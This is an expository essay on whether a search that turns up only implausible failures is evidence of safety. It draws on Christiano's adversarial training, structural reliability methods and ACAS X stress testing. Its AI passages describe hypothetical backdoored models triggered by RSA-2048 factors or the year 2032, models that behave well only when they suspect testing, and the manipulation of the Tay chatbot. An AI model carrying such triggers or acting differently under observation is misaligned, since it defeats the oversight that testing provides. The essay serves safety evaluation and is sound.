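# Implausible Failure Cases as Evidence of an AI Policy's Safety

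## The argument from implausible failures and what it assumes

To judge whether an automated system is safe enough to use, engineers often try to make it fail. They simulate rare encounters for an aircraft's collision warning system, stage odd traffic for a driverless car, or write manipulative prompts for a language model. A determined search usually finds some failures. Developers often reply that these would hardly ever happen in practice. Sometimes they also treat the oddity of the failures as a good sign, reasoning that the system must be fairly safe if a hard search could find nothing worse.

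A policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that a system uses to choose its actions from what it observes. A failure case is a specific input or sequence of events on which the policy behaves unacceptably, and failure cases with the same cause make up a failure mode. The deployment distribution describes how often each situation arises in real use. The failure probability is the total probability of all failure cases, including those nobody has found.

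Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Testers searched for failure cases of the policy.
2. The search produced some, and all of them were implausible.
3. If the policy had plausible failure cases, the search would probably have produced at least one.
4. So the policy probably has few plausible failure cases or none.
5. So it will fail rarely enough in use to be safe to deploy.

The first two lines report observations. The rest is inference, though it has some merit. Testers who have searched hard and found only strange failures know more than testers who have not searched. They may even know more than testers who searched and found nothing, because the strange failures show that their search can find failures.

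### An early version in AI alignment

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), made an early version of the argument in 2016. It concerned catastrophes, which are events so bad that nobody is willing to let them happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Learning from mistakes is little use here, because the system would have to cause a catastrophe before it could learn from it.

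In his model, a system goes through a series of episodes, and each episode leaves a transcript of what the system observed and did. A judge can inspect any transcript, including an invented one, and mark it as catastrophic. The judge should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning people have a right to expect the system to handle them.

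The plausibility condition keeps the problem solvable. If testers could feed a car's cameras footage of an empty motorway while it drove down a residential street, no policy could avoid every bad outcome, and testers would learn nothing about the policy from a crash. The condition also depends partly on what people can fairly demand. A competent driver ought to cope with some very rare situations, so "plausible" in Christiano's sense does not simply mean "common".

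Training then becomes a game in which an adversary plays the part of the environment and tries to produce a catastrophic transcript. If it succeeds, the transcript goes into the system's training data with a penalty and the game starts again. Once the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row, the system moves on to a real episode. Christiano cast the adversary as a red team, a group of people or programs that tries to find a system's failures before its users do. If a good red team cannot produce a plausible catastrophe, that is some reason to hope that the real world will not produce one either. An implausible transcript does not count as a win, so a red team that finds only implausible failures loses, however many it finds. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, later tried training against an adversary on a language generation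 task.

Christiano did not think the method could work alone. It provably converges if the adversary can search all possible environments, but that search is exponentially large, and an adversary with realistic computing resources can cover only a small fraction of it. In 2018 he illustrated the problem by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 25th failure would then take about a year to find and the 35th more than a thousand years, so testing for a thousand times longer would find only about ten more failures. The world in which the system operates is far more complex than any training procedure and will produce failures that the testers never could.

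He also gave an example, which he called silly, of a failure that no amount of ordinary searching would expose. In it, a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and then turns harmful. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published, so a red team cannot write that input now, though somebody may be able to one day.

The judge could also miss a failure. A capable system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person reading the transcript, and a red team that produced such a transcript would not know it had succeeded. Christiano therefore wanted the judge to consist of people assisted by AI who, together, were more competent than the system being trained.

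### What "implausible" can mean

Developers use the word for at least three different things, and the difference matters because each calls for different evidence.

A failure may be unlikely, meaning that it has low probability under the deployment distribution. In an overview of methods for testing autonomous systems, the Stanford AI Lab describes a search that found failures in an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The failures involved complicated movements by the lead car that random sampling would rarely have produced. Such a drive is possible and happens at some rate, so calling the failure implausible is a claim about that rate.

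A failure may also be unrealistic, meaning that its circumstances could not arise or would not look real to the system. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet, and behaves well only until then. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but an intelligent model would probably spot inconsistencies and work out that it was being tested. If a model misbehaved on crudely redated articles, the nonsense in them may have caused the misbehaviour, and the model would never be given those articles in real use. Good behaviour would be just as hard to interpret, since the model might simply have noticed that the articles were fake.

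A failure may also be adversary-dependent, meaning it happens only if someone works to cause it. DeepMind (2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and took down within 16 hours. Several hostile users had got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this particular attack. Such a failure has no natural frequency, because its rate depends on who wants it to happen and what they know. Once a method is public, the failure can go from never happening to happening constantly within hours.

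A failure case can be implausible in ordinary use but plausible in an attack. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes using one language model to write test inputs for another. The method sensibly aims for well-formed natural language, so that the failures it finds resemble those users may meet, and avoids the nonsensical character strings that other automated searches produce. An ordinary user will almost never type such a string by accident, but an attacker who has one can paste it in repeatedly.

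### What the search was looking for

The significance of finding only implausible failures depends on what the search was set up to find. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three safety validation tasks. In its notation, x is a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other drivers. A simulator turns x into a course of events f(x), and p(x) describes how likely x is in the real environment. The safety property ψ is the requirement the system should meet, and "f(x) ∉ ψ" means that the events violate it.

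- Falsification looks for any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the x that maximises p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Failure probability estimation computes P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not, with x drawn according to p.

The definition of falsification does not include the likelihood p(x). A tool that does pure falsification returns whichever failure it can reach most easily, and in a large space of disturbances that failure will often be implausible. This would be expected whether or not the policy also has ordinary failures, so an implausible failure found this way is little evidence that ordinary ones are absent.

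A completed search for the most likely failure is much better evidence. If that failure has a very low probability, so does every other single failure, but their total probability can still be large. For example, if the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million per episode, and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the total failure probability is about 1 in 200 per episode. Structural engineers have a method for estimating the total from the most likely failure, but it works only if the failures are distributed around that point in certain ways.

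Real search tools tend to mix these aims. Corso and colleagues describe cost functions that measure how close a simulated run came to disaster and add a term favouring likely disturbances, with a weight the user picks. They also mention a driving study that penalised simulated road users for breaking traffic rules. The testers' settings therefore partly determine how odd the failures look, and a developer who cites this oddity as evidence of safety should report the settings.

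Corso and colleagues count a system as safe if testers have adequately explored the possible disturbances and found no failure, or if the computed failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. The argument from implausible failures meets neither criterion as it stands, because the testers did find failures and nobody computed the probability. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, likewise treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques.

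### The premises

For the argument to carry weight, five things have to be true, or near enough:

1. The search would have found more plausible failures if the policy had any.
2. The testers judged plausibility correctly.
3. The failures found account for most of the risk.
4. Deployment will resemble what the testers assumed.
5. Exposure, the number of occasions on which the deployed system could fail, is small enough.

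The strength of this evidence depends on the probability, d, that the search detects plausible failures when they exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance before testing that the policy has plausible failures, and that if it has none, the search always finds implausible ones. Finding only implausible failures then lowers the 50% to (1 − d)/(2 − d). That is about 9% if d is 0.9, but about 47% if d is 0.1, in which case the testers have learned almost nothing. A developer who relies on the argument is therefore assuming some value of d, and it is rarely clear where that value comes from.

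There is reason to fear that d is low for AI systems. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, lists three ways in which a system can go through adversarial training and still behave catastrophically. Users may enter inputs that the red team never considered. Attackers may search with more resources than the red team had. An intelligent system may also deliberately avoid bad behaviour when it suspects that it is in training, a problem that more computing power would not obviously fix. The Center suggests treating a red team as a process that generates inputs with various probabilities, and estimating how likely that process is to produce a catastrophe even if it has not yet done so. Wu (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of making such estimates and found that several beat plain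 sampling, but the models were tiny, and nobody has shown that the methods work at the scale of deployed systems.

Aviation regulators require whoever judges a failure implausible to prove it. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers had to assume that further failures would follow a first one on the same flight, unless they could show that the combination was "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, gives the European definition of that phrase as a condition so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, exempts certain evacuation equipment from the general probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. It accepts specific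 design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI developer who cannot say how likely a situation is could likewise design for it without first deciding whether it is plausible.

The assumption that the failures found account for most of the risk can be false even if every one of them is harmless in practice. Each failure case is one example of a failure mode, and ordinary inputs may trigger other failures with the same cause. Christiano's 2018 writing gives a reason for this concern. He distinguished failures in which a system meets something new and performs incompetently from failures in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Training makes a model competent only at things it does during training, so a failure of the competent kind, however contrived its trigger, probably uses machinery that also runs on ordinary inputs. If a test exposes such machinery, the absurdity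 of the test's premise is little evidence that the model is safe.

Conditions in deployment can drift away from those of the test. Hilton gives this as the main reason for caring about probabilities too small to measure by sampling, because they can rise a great deal when the distribution of inputs shifts. In his 2032 example, the trigger appears in no real document the model sees before that year but in many afterwards. An accurate estimate of the failure rate before 2032 could therefore be useless afterwards.

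### Exposure

Even if the other premises hold, a small probability per occasion has to be multiplied by the number of occasions. Take a failure mode with a probability of one in a billion per episode, in a system that goes through 100 million episodes a year. The expected number of failures is

10⁻⁹ × 10⁸ = 0.1 per year,

or one every ten years on average. For a failure that wastes a user's time this is negligible. For one that kills several hundred people it may not be. Now suppose that the policy has twenty such modes, each as improbable as the first. The expected number becomes 2 per year, and if the failures occur independently the chance of getting through a year without any is about 14%. A reviewer who took the twenty modes one at a time could wave each of them through.

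The sum also includes modes that the testers never found. *AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, shows how regulators dealt with this problem. They wanted the probability of a serious accident from system failures to stay below one in 10 million per flight hour, but nobody could check this before analysing all of an aeroplane's systems together. So they assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's word, that an aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Dividing the target equally among them gave each condition an allowance of one in a billion per flight hour. If an aeroplane had 1,000 such conditions, each could stay within its allowance while the total reached ten times the target.

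## Structural engineering: failure probability from the most likely failure

Structural engineers have a standard way to calculate the total probability of failure from the most likely failure, called the first-order reliability method (FORM). It uses a measure that Hasofer and Lind proposed in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). When its conditions hold, showing that a beam's most likely failure is very improbable comes close to showing that any failure of the beam is very improbable. These conditions are demanding, and it is easy to construct cases in which the method is wrong by many orders of magnitude.

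The simplest case is a beam with a resistance R, the load it can bear, and a load effect E, the load it has to bear. Engineers know neither exactly, so they treat both as random. They define a performance function g = R − E, so the beam survives if g is positive and fails if g is zero or negative. The points where g = 0 form the failure boundary. Real problems have more variables, such as the dimensions of the beam or errors in the engineer's formulas, but g plays the same role.

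### The design point

The method has four steps:

1. Convert every uncertain quantity into a standard normal variable, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A load at its 99th percentile, for example, becomes 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with a probability of 99%. If some quantities depend on others, the conversion also has to remove the dependence.
2. Find the point on the failure boundary that lies nearest the origin. This is the design point.
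3. Measure its distance from the origin. This is the reliability index, β.
4. Estimate the failure probability as Φ(−β), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

At the origin, every quantity takes its median value. The probability density at a distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the nearest failure has the highest density. The last step replaces the true failure boundary with a flat one that touches it at the design point. Failure then depends on a single standard normal variable, measured along the line from the origin to the design point, and the beam fails when that variable exceeds β.

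Suppose that strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, that load has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 4, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. If u is the standardised strength and v the standardised load, then R = 50 + 5u and E = 30 + 4v, and the beam fails when

20 + 5u − 4v ≤ 0.

The boundary is a straight line, and its distance from the origin is

β = 20 / √(5² + 4²) ≈ 3.12.

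Φ(−3.12) is about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100. The design point lies at u ≈ −2.44 and v ≈ 1.95, which corresponds to a strength and a load both near 37.8. The most likely failure is therefore a rather weak beam under a rather heavy load. A beam that failed under the average load would need a strength four standard deviations below its mean, which is further from the origin than the design point. The answer is exact because the boundary is flat in this example.

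Engineers had a reliability index before 1974, but its value depended on how they wrote the failure condition. They divided the mean of g by its standard deviation, using a linear approximation around the average values if g was not linear. *Reliability Index of Simply Supported Beam Based on HL Method* shows the problem with two forms of the same condition, R − E ≤ 0 and ln R − ln E ≤ 0. For the beam above, the first gives an index of 3.12 and the second 3.06, although the same beams fail under both. The gap can be wider in other problems. Hasofer and Lind measured the distance to the failure boundary, which stays in the same place however the engineer writes the equation.

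The method also takes little computation. According to Vrouwenvelder (2014), with n variables, each step of the search for the design point takes n + 1 evaluations of the performance function. Ten steps with ten variables would therefore take 110 evaluations. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 14,000 by random simulation, with a relative standard error of 10%, would take about 1.4 million.

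### Targets in the Eurocodes

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, state how large β should be. BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the British edition of the standard on which the others rest, recommends these minimum values:

| Reliability class | Examples | β for one year | β for 50 years | Φ(−β) for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Greenhouses, farm buildings that people rarely enter | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
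| RC2 | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| RC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

If the figures for the example beam describe a 50-year period, its β of 3.12 is too low even for a greenhouse. *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (Formichi, 2025) gives 3.8 as the central reference value in the forthcoming second generation of the Eurocodes too, though national authorities set the target. They may consider the consequences of failure, public aversion to it and the expense of preventing it. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, part of a model code for probabilistic design, recommends lower targets for existing structures because strengthening a structure usually costs more than building it stronger in the first place.

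Designers seldom calculate β themselves. The standard gives them a simpler test based on the same idea. They choose a design strength that the true strength has only a Φ(−0.8β) probability of falling below, and a design load that the true load has only a Φ(−0.7β) probability of exceeding. The structure passes if the design strength is at least the design load. With a target β of 3.8, the example beam has a design strength of 34.8 and a design load of 40.6, so it fails. Raising its mean strength to about 55.8 would make it pass.

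In everyday practice the engineer simplifies further, multiplying typical loads and dividing typical strengths by fixed safety factors. Either way, the engineer checks one deliberately improbable combination of weak material and heavy load, and if the structure survives it, infers that all failures together are rare. A developer reasons similarly when citing the implausibility of the failures testers found as evidence of safety. But the engineer knows where the tested combination lies relative to the other failures, and has a theory of why it can represent them all.

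### When the approximation holds

FORM is accurate if one design point is much closer to the origin than the rest of the failure boundary and the boundary is nearly flat around it. Vrouwenvelder says that it works very well for linear or almost linear boundaries, and that a second-order version can correct for local curvature. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, compared the index with exact solutions and found extremely good agreement, but they could only test problems simple enough to have exact solutions, and Hasofer had co-invented the index. Ansys' *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)*, the documentation for a commercial simulation package, notes that the method provides no measure of its accuracy, such as a confidence level.

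There is a more general justification in large deviation theory, the branch of probability that studies how quickly rare events become rarer. Suppose that each uncertain quantity equals a small number ε times a standard normal variable, and that ε shrinks while the failure region stays where it is, with its nearest point at a distance β from the origin. For failure regions of any ordinary shape,

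ε² ln P_fail → −β²/2.

The limit depends only on the distance to the nearest failure, and not on curvature, other failure modes or the number of variables, because when the noise is small enough, failures almost always happen in the least unlikely way. But the theorem determines only the exponent. If a system had ten equally near design points instead of one, its failure probability would be about ten times as high and the limit would be the same. An engineer also can't use the theorem to determine whether the noise in a particular problem is small enough.

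The calculated failure probability also depends on the assumed distributions. For simplicity, the Eurocode targets assume normal distributions for variable loads such as wind, although extreme value distributions would be more appropriate, according to BSI's text. If the load on the example beam follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly maxima, with the same mean of 30 and standard deviation of 4, the failure probability rises from about 0.0009 to about 0.0033. The increase comes from the shape of the load's tail, which engineers rarely observe. JCSS's *Reliability* therefore tells engineers to use standardised types of distribution, which at least makes β comparable between structures.

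### Three ways for it to fail

The probabilities of separate failure modes add up, as they do for the failure conditions of an aeroplane. The Eurocode targets apply to individual structural members, and the underlying definition of failure probability covers one failure mode at a time. If a building had 100 members that failed independently, each with a β of exactly 3.8, the chance of at least one failing within 50 years would be about 0.7%, a hundred times the chance for a single member. The true figure will be lower because real members share loads and materials, so their failures tend to coincide.

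More distant modes can even account for most of the total failure probability. Suppose a system has one failure mode at a distance of 3 and 10,000 independent modes at a distance of 4. The nearest mode has a probability of about 0.13%, while the others have a combined probability of about 27%. Repairing the most likely failure would barely make the system safer. Few people would expect a steel frame to have 10,000 unrelated ways of failing, but it is much harder to rule this out for a learned policy.

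It can also be unclear which failure is the most likely. For continuous quantities, a tester ranks failures by probability density, which changes when the tester expresses the same quantity differently. Suppose a car's sensor multiplies the true distance to an obstacle by an error factor X, where ln X is a standard normal variable. The car brakes too late if X is 4 or more, and dangerously hard if X is 1/8 or less. The density of X is about 0.37 at X = 1/8 and 0.04 at X = 4, so the most likely failure is an underestimate of the distance. If the tester uses ln X instead, the densities at the same two points are about 0.05 and 0.15, and the most likely failure is an overestimate.

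Both descriptions give a probability of 1.9% for failure by hard braking and 8.3% for failure by late braking. They differ only in which single point is most likely. FORM avoids this ambiguity by always converting to standard normal variables first, which gives the more useful answer here. Hasofer and Lind's index does not change when an engineer rewrites the failure condition, but if a search tool maximises the density of its raw inputs, its "most likely failure" may partly depend on whether a programmer entered an error as a ratio or as a logarithm.

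The method's worst errors occur when it underestimates the volume of the failure region. For example, suppose a system depends on 100 independent standard normal variables and fails whenever the point they define lies more than 9 units from the origin. The nearest failure is at a distance of 9, so β = 9. The estimated failure probability is therefore Φ(−9), or about 1 in 10¹⁹, but the system fails about 92% of the time.

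The density at any one failure point is tiny compared with the density at the origin, but there is far more space away from the origin than near it. In 100 dimensions, the volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r⁹⁹, so the probability of lying at distance r is proportional to r⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2), which peaks at a radius of about 9.95. A typical draw therefore lies about 10 units from the origin, inside the failure region, and the point of highest density, with all 100 variables at zero, practically never occurs.

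FORM also underestimates the failure probability in systems with far fewer than 100 variables. If a system fails beyond a radius of 3, FORM gives a failure probability of 0.13% regardless of the number of variables, but the true probability is 1.1% with two variables and 53% with ten. Moderately reducing the noise does not make FORM accurate either, despite the large deviation result. Halving the noise in the 100-variable system lowers its failure probability from 92% to about 2 in 10²⁵, which is safe by any standard. FORM would then give about 1 in 10⁷², which is too small by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷.

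Few structures have a failure region that surrounds the origin, but tests of automated systems normally involve many dimensions. A simulated drive may include new sensor errors at every time step, and each error is a separate variable. The most likely sequence then has no errors at all, even though a typical drive has many.

### Looking at all the failures

Researchers who validate automated systems have developed methods that do not rely on a single point. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used one set of tests to find individual failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the failure probability. Their main example was a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's camera. The tests used flight simulator images with different glide slope angles and distances to the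 runway, and the network failed if it missed the runway.

The method needs an operational model, which gives the probability of each combination of angle and distance in use. Moss and colleagues assumed that angles were normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of half a degree, and gave shorter distances more weight because detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts whether the network will fail at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is. Each round of testing added three points: one where the prediction was uncertain, one near the predicted failure boundary, and one drawn from the predicted failure region in proportion to its likelihood in use.

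After 333 rounds, the network had failed in 571 of 999 tests, and the failures fell in several separate regions. The researchers took the most likely failure to be the observed failure with the highest likelihood under the operational model. To estimate the total probability of failure, they laid a fine grid over all angles and distances, added up the likelihood of the grid points where the statistical model predicted failure, and divided by the likelihood of all the grid points. The result was 0.0058, or about 1 in 170.

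The network failed in 57% of the tests but would fail in only about 0.6% of situations drawn from the operational model. The first figure is high because the search targeted failures, so it is very little evidence of how safe the network is in use. The likelihood of the most likely failure, 0.02, can't replace the second figure because it is a density, not a probability. The 0.6% estimate (1 in 170) applies to single images, so it is not the chance of a failed landing.

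An artificial problem with two separate failure regions shows why the search needed all three kinds of point. With 90 tests, a version that only refined the failure boundary misestimated the failure probability by 94%, compared with about 4% for the full method. Moss and colleagues explain that refining boundaries without exploring tends to exploit a single failure mode. They warn that the estimate for the runway detector depends heavily on the operational model, which they recommend learning from flight data. They varied only two quantities, so their result does not show that the approach would work with hundreds.

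In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) wanted to estimate the whole distribution of failures, which is the probability of each possible course of events given that the system fails. They argue that methods that search for one failure tend to settle on a single failure mode. These methods include adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure. An engineer deciding what to repair also needs to know about the other modes.

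Their method starts with a random sequence of disturbances and repeatedly changes it, using the simulation's gradients to find changes that bring failure closer. It favours sequences that are both likely and harmful. It runs several searches from different starting points, because a single search may never leave the first failure mode it reaches. The researchers tested the method on a neural network balancing a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, and a lunar lander with noisy instruments. Between 16% and 98% of their samples were failures, depending on the system, compared with 0.3% or less for plain random sampling.

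The samples showed kinds of failure that the single most likely failure would have hidden. The pendulum's most likely failures were falls in one direction, but it could also fall the other way, sometimes after pausing. In the most likely collisions with the pedestrian, the pedestrian walked more or less normally and sensor errors caused the crash. In others the pedestrian moved sideways, and in extreme cases the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. Delecki and colleagues think these extreme cases may not matter much for the car's safety, but that they raise the question of who is to blame. A developer might reasonably dismiss them, but not the collisions caused by sensor errors.

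Samples of this kind show what failures look like, but estimating how often failures happen takes a further calculation. If each search stays within one failure mode, the number of samples from a mode may reflect where the searches started more than how probable the mode is. The method also works only if the simulation can supply gradients, which rules out many commercial simulators and any test in the physical world.

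### What β leaves out

Even in structural engineering, where FORM works best, β is a poor guide to how often structures collapse. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design cases that followed the standard's rules. The target was 3.8, and the average was between 3.48 and 3.74, depending on which of three permitted rules for combining loads they applied. Under the rule with the highest average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Taken literally, these values mean that the probability of failure over 50 years is 1 in 120 for some designs that satisfy the rule and 1 in 290,000 for others.

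*Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* also reports a wide scatter, but its averages are generally above the target. The results seem to depend a lot on the assumptions, and Köhler and colleagues say this about their own figures. They add that, after about 20 years of practice, nobody has reported more failures as a result of using any of the three rules.

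That record probably does more to justify the Eurocodes than the calculated probabilities do. According to BSI's text, most of the safety factors come from calibration to a long tradition of building. Formichi describes an optimisation based on the calculated probabilities that put the safety factor for snow at 2.35 rather than the existing 1.5. A background report to the standard urged caution, partly because the theory was open to question and partly because the existing factors had no record of unsatisfactory performance. Developers of a new kind of automated system have no comparable record to check their probabilities against.

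The largest omission from the design calculation is human error, such as designers making mistakes in calculations and builders leaving out reinforcement or using the wrong material. According to BSI's text, the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on such errors. The text therefore calls its failure probabilities "notional" and says that β does not necessarily indicate how often structures fail. The new generation of the standard also makes no allowance for gross human errors.

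Suppose one building in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that gives it a 10% chance of collapsing within 50 years. Mistakes then add 10 in 100,000 to the average probability of collapse, more than the 7 in 100,000 that corresponds to a β of 3.8. Strengthening every building until β reached 4.3 would remove most of the calculated risk, but it would not reduce the risk from mistakes if they were bad enough. The same problem affects any very small calculated risk, because the chance of an error in the analysis may be far larger.

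The Eurocodes deal with human error mainly through checking. For the highest reliability class, BSI's text recommends that a separate organisation check the design and that a third party inspect the construction. For the lowest class, the designer may check their own work. The standards also require robustness, which the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes as the ability to withstand events such as explosions, impacts or the consequences of human error without damage out of proportion to the cause. An engineer can design a building so that losing one column does not bring down the rest, without estimating how likely a mistake is to remove that column.

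## ACAS X: searching for the most likely aircraft collision

FORM, the structural engineers' method, needs a formula for when a beam fails. Nobody has such a formula for two aircraft, their pilots and the software that warns them about each other, so engineers have to search simulated flights for the most likely collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) did this with prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for large aircraft. They found near collisions in about a fifth of the encounters they searched, but judged that such events would be rare in practice. Their results formed part of the case for ACAS X, which RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted in September 2018 as the successor to the existing system, TCAS.

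### What the system does

Air traffic control normally keeps aircraft apart, and a collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection if that fails. The system tracks nearby aircraft and issues a traffic alert to warn the pilots when one is close. It can also issue a resolution advisory instructing them to climb, descend or keep to a certain vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. If both aircraft have such a system, the systems exchange messages so that the pilots do not both climb or both descend.

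TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects the paths of both aircraft forward at constant speed and picks the mildest advisory that would keep them far enough apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025), a review of the field, cites an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and the pilots respond. But TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and the effects of small changes to its rules are hard to predict.

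ACAS X uses a table of expected penalties instead. The designers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision and calculates the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. The calculation assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones.

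Engineers measure the safety of these systems by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This means they don't have to model the shape of each aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision.

### How the search works

The simulation advances in one-second steps and draws random disturbances at each step. In these tests, the disturbances were the choices of speed, climb and turn that pilots made when no advisory overrode them. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of these choices from a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar records of US air traffic. Everything else followed fixed rules. The sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed an initial advisory after five seconds and any later change after three. The search therefore could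 not find a near collision that involved a faulty sensor reading or a pilot who never obeyed, however common such events might be.

Let s_t be the state of the simulation at second t, x_t the disturbances in that second and p(x_t | s_t) their probability density. If E is the set of failure states and T is the time at which the simulation ends, adaptive stress testing tries to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T ∈ E.

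It does this by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the program's actions are the disturbances, and the reward has three parts:

- For each second before the end, the program receives log p(x_t | s_t).
- If the flight ends in a near collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the flight ends without one, it loses d points, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach.

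Adding the logarithms of the densities gives the logarithm of their product. A three-second path with densities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 receives ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1, which is ln 0.01, or about −4.6. Among paths that end in a near collision, the one with the highest reward is therefore the one with the highest density. The distance penalty lets the program learn from safe flights too, because a narrow miss is penalized less than a wide one.

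The penalty also makes practically any failure score higher than a safe flight. If d is in feet, a flight without a near collision loses at least 100 points, whereas the log density of the least likely failure in the paper is only about −43. Likelihood therefore matters mainly when the program has found several failures. If it has found only a bizarre one, it will return that one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as compiled software, and the researchers could not read its internal state. So they had the search program choose random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search program can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

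To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a seed, and each level is one second of flight. At each point the program follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward from that branch onwards, N is the number of times the program has reached the point, n is the number of times it has taken the branch, and c controls how much it explores. The second term is large for branches that the program has rarely tried. When it reaches a point outside the tree, the program adds that point, completes the flight with random seeds and uses the reward to update its averages.

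The program also keeps adding branches, up to about 0.5 N^0.85 at each point. Each two-aircraft encounter gets 2,000 simulated flights, after which the starting point can have about 320 branches. With so many branches, the tree probably reaches only a few seconds into most flights, and random seeds determine the rest. The search is certain to converge on the best path only as the number of simulations grows without limit. In practice, the "most likely failure" was the best-scoring of 2,000 flights.

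This matters for the claim in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of all others. Even for single failures, the bound holds only if the search has found the true maximum. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method can settle on a local maximum and that it needs accurate models.

Still, when both methods had the same computing time on a laptop, the tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none. The search can evidently detect failures that a modest amount of ordinary testing would miss. But because the count rose with computing time, a search that stops early has probably not found every failure. Lee and colleagues say that when a search found no near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one.

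### What it found

For the two-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions from the radar-based model, and the search found a near collision from 18 of them. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft. In others, an aircraft turned or changed altitude unusually fast, or the pilot moved against the advisory during the delay before obeying it. Lee and colleagues say pilots do not normally do this, although one crew flew against its advisory before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. Most of the near collisions had several causes.

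In the three-aircraft tests, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. The aircraft began on a circle, evenly spaced and all heading for the centre, where they would have met after about 40 seconds. The researchers drew speeds and heights uniformly from set ranges instead of using traffic data, so the 25% is not an estimate of how often three aircraft nearly collide in real traffic.

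Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the system it would replace. Their method, differential adaptive stress testing, ran two copies of each encounter from the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The reward favoured flights in which ACAS X failed while TCAS kept the aircraft well apart. They kept the ten best-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting positions, 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 contained a near collision, and the researchers judged all of them "operationally rare". When they swapped the two systems and looked for failures that occurred only with TCAS, they found 39.

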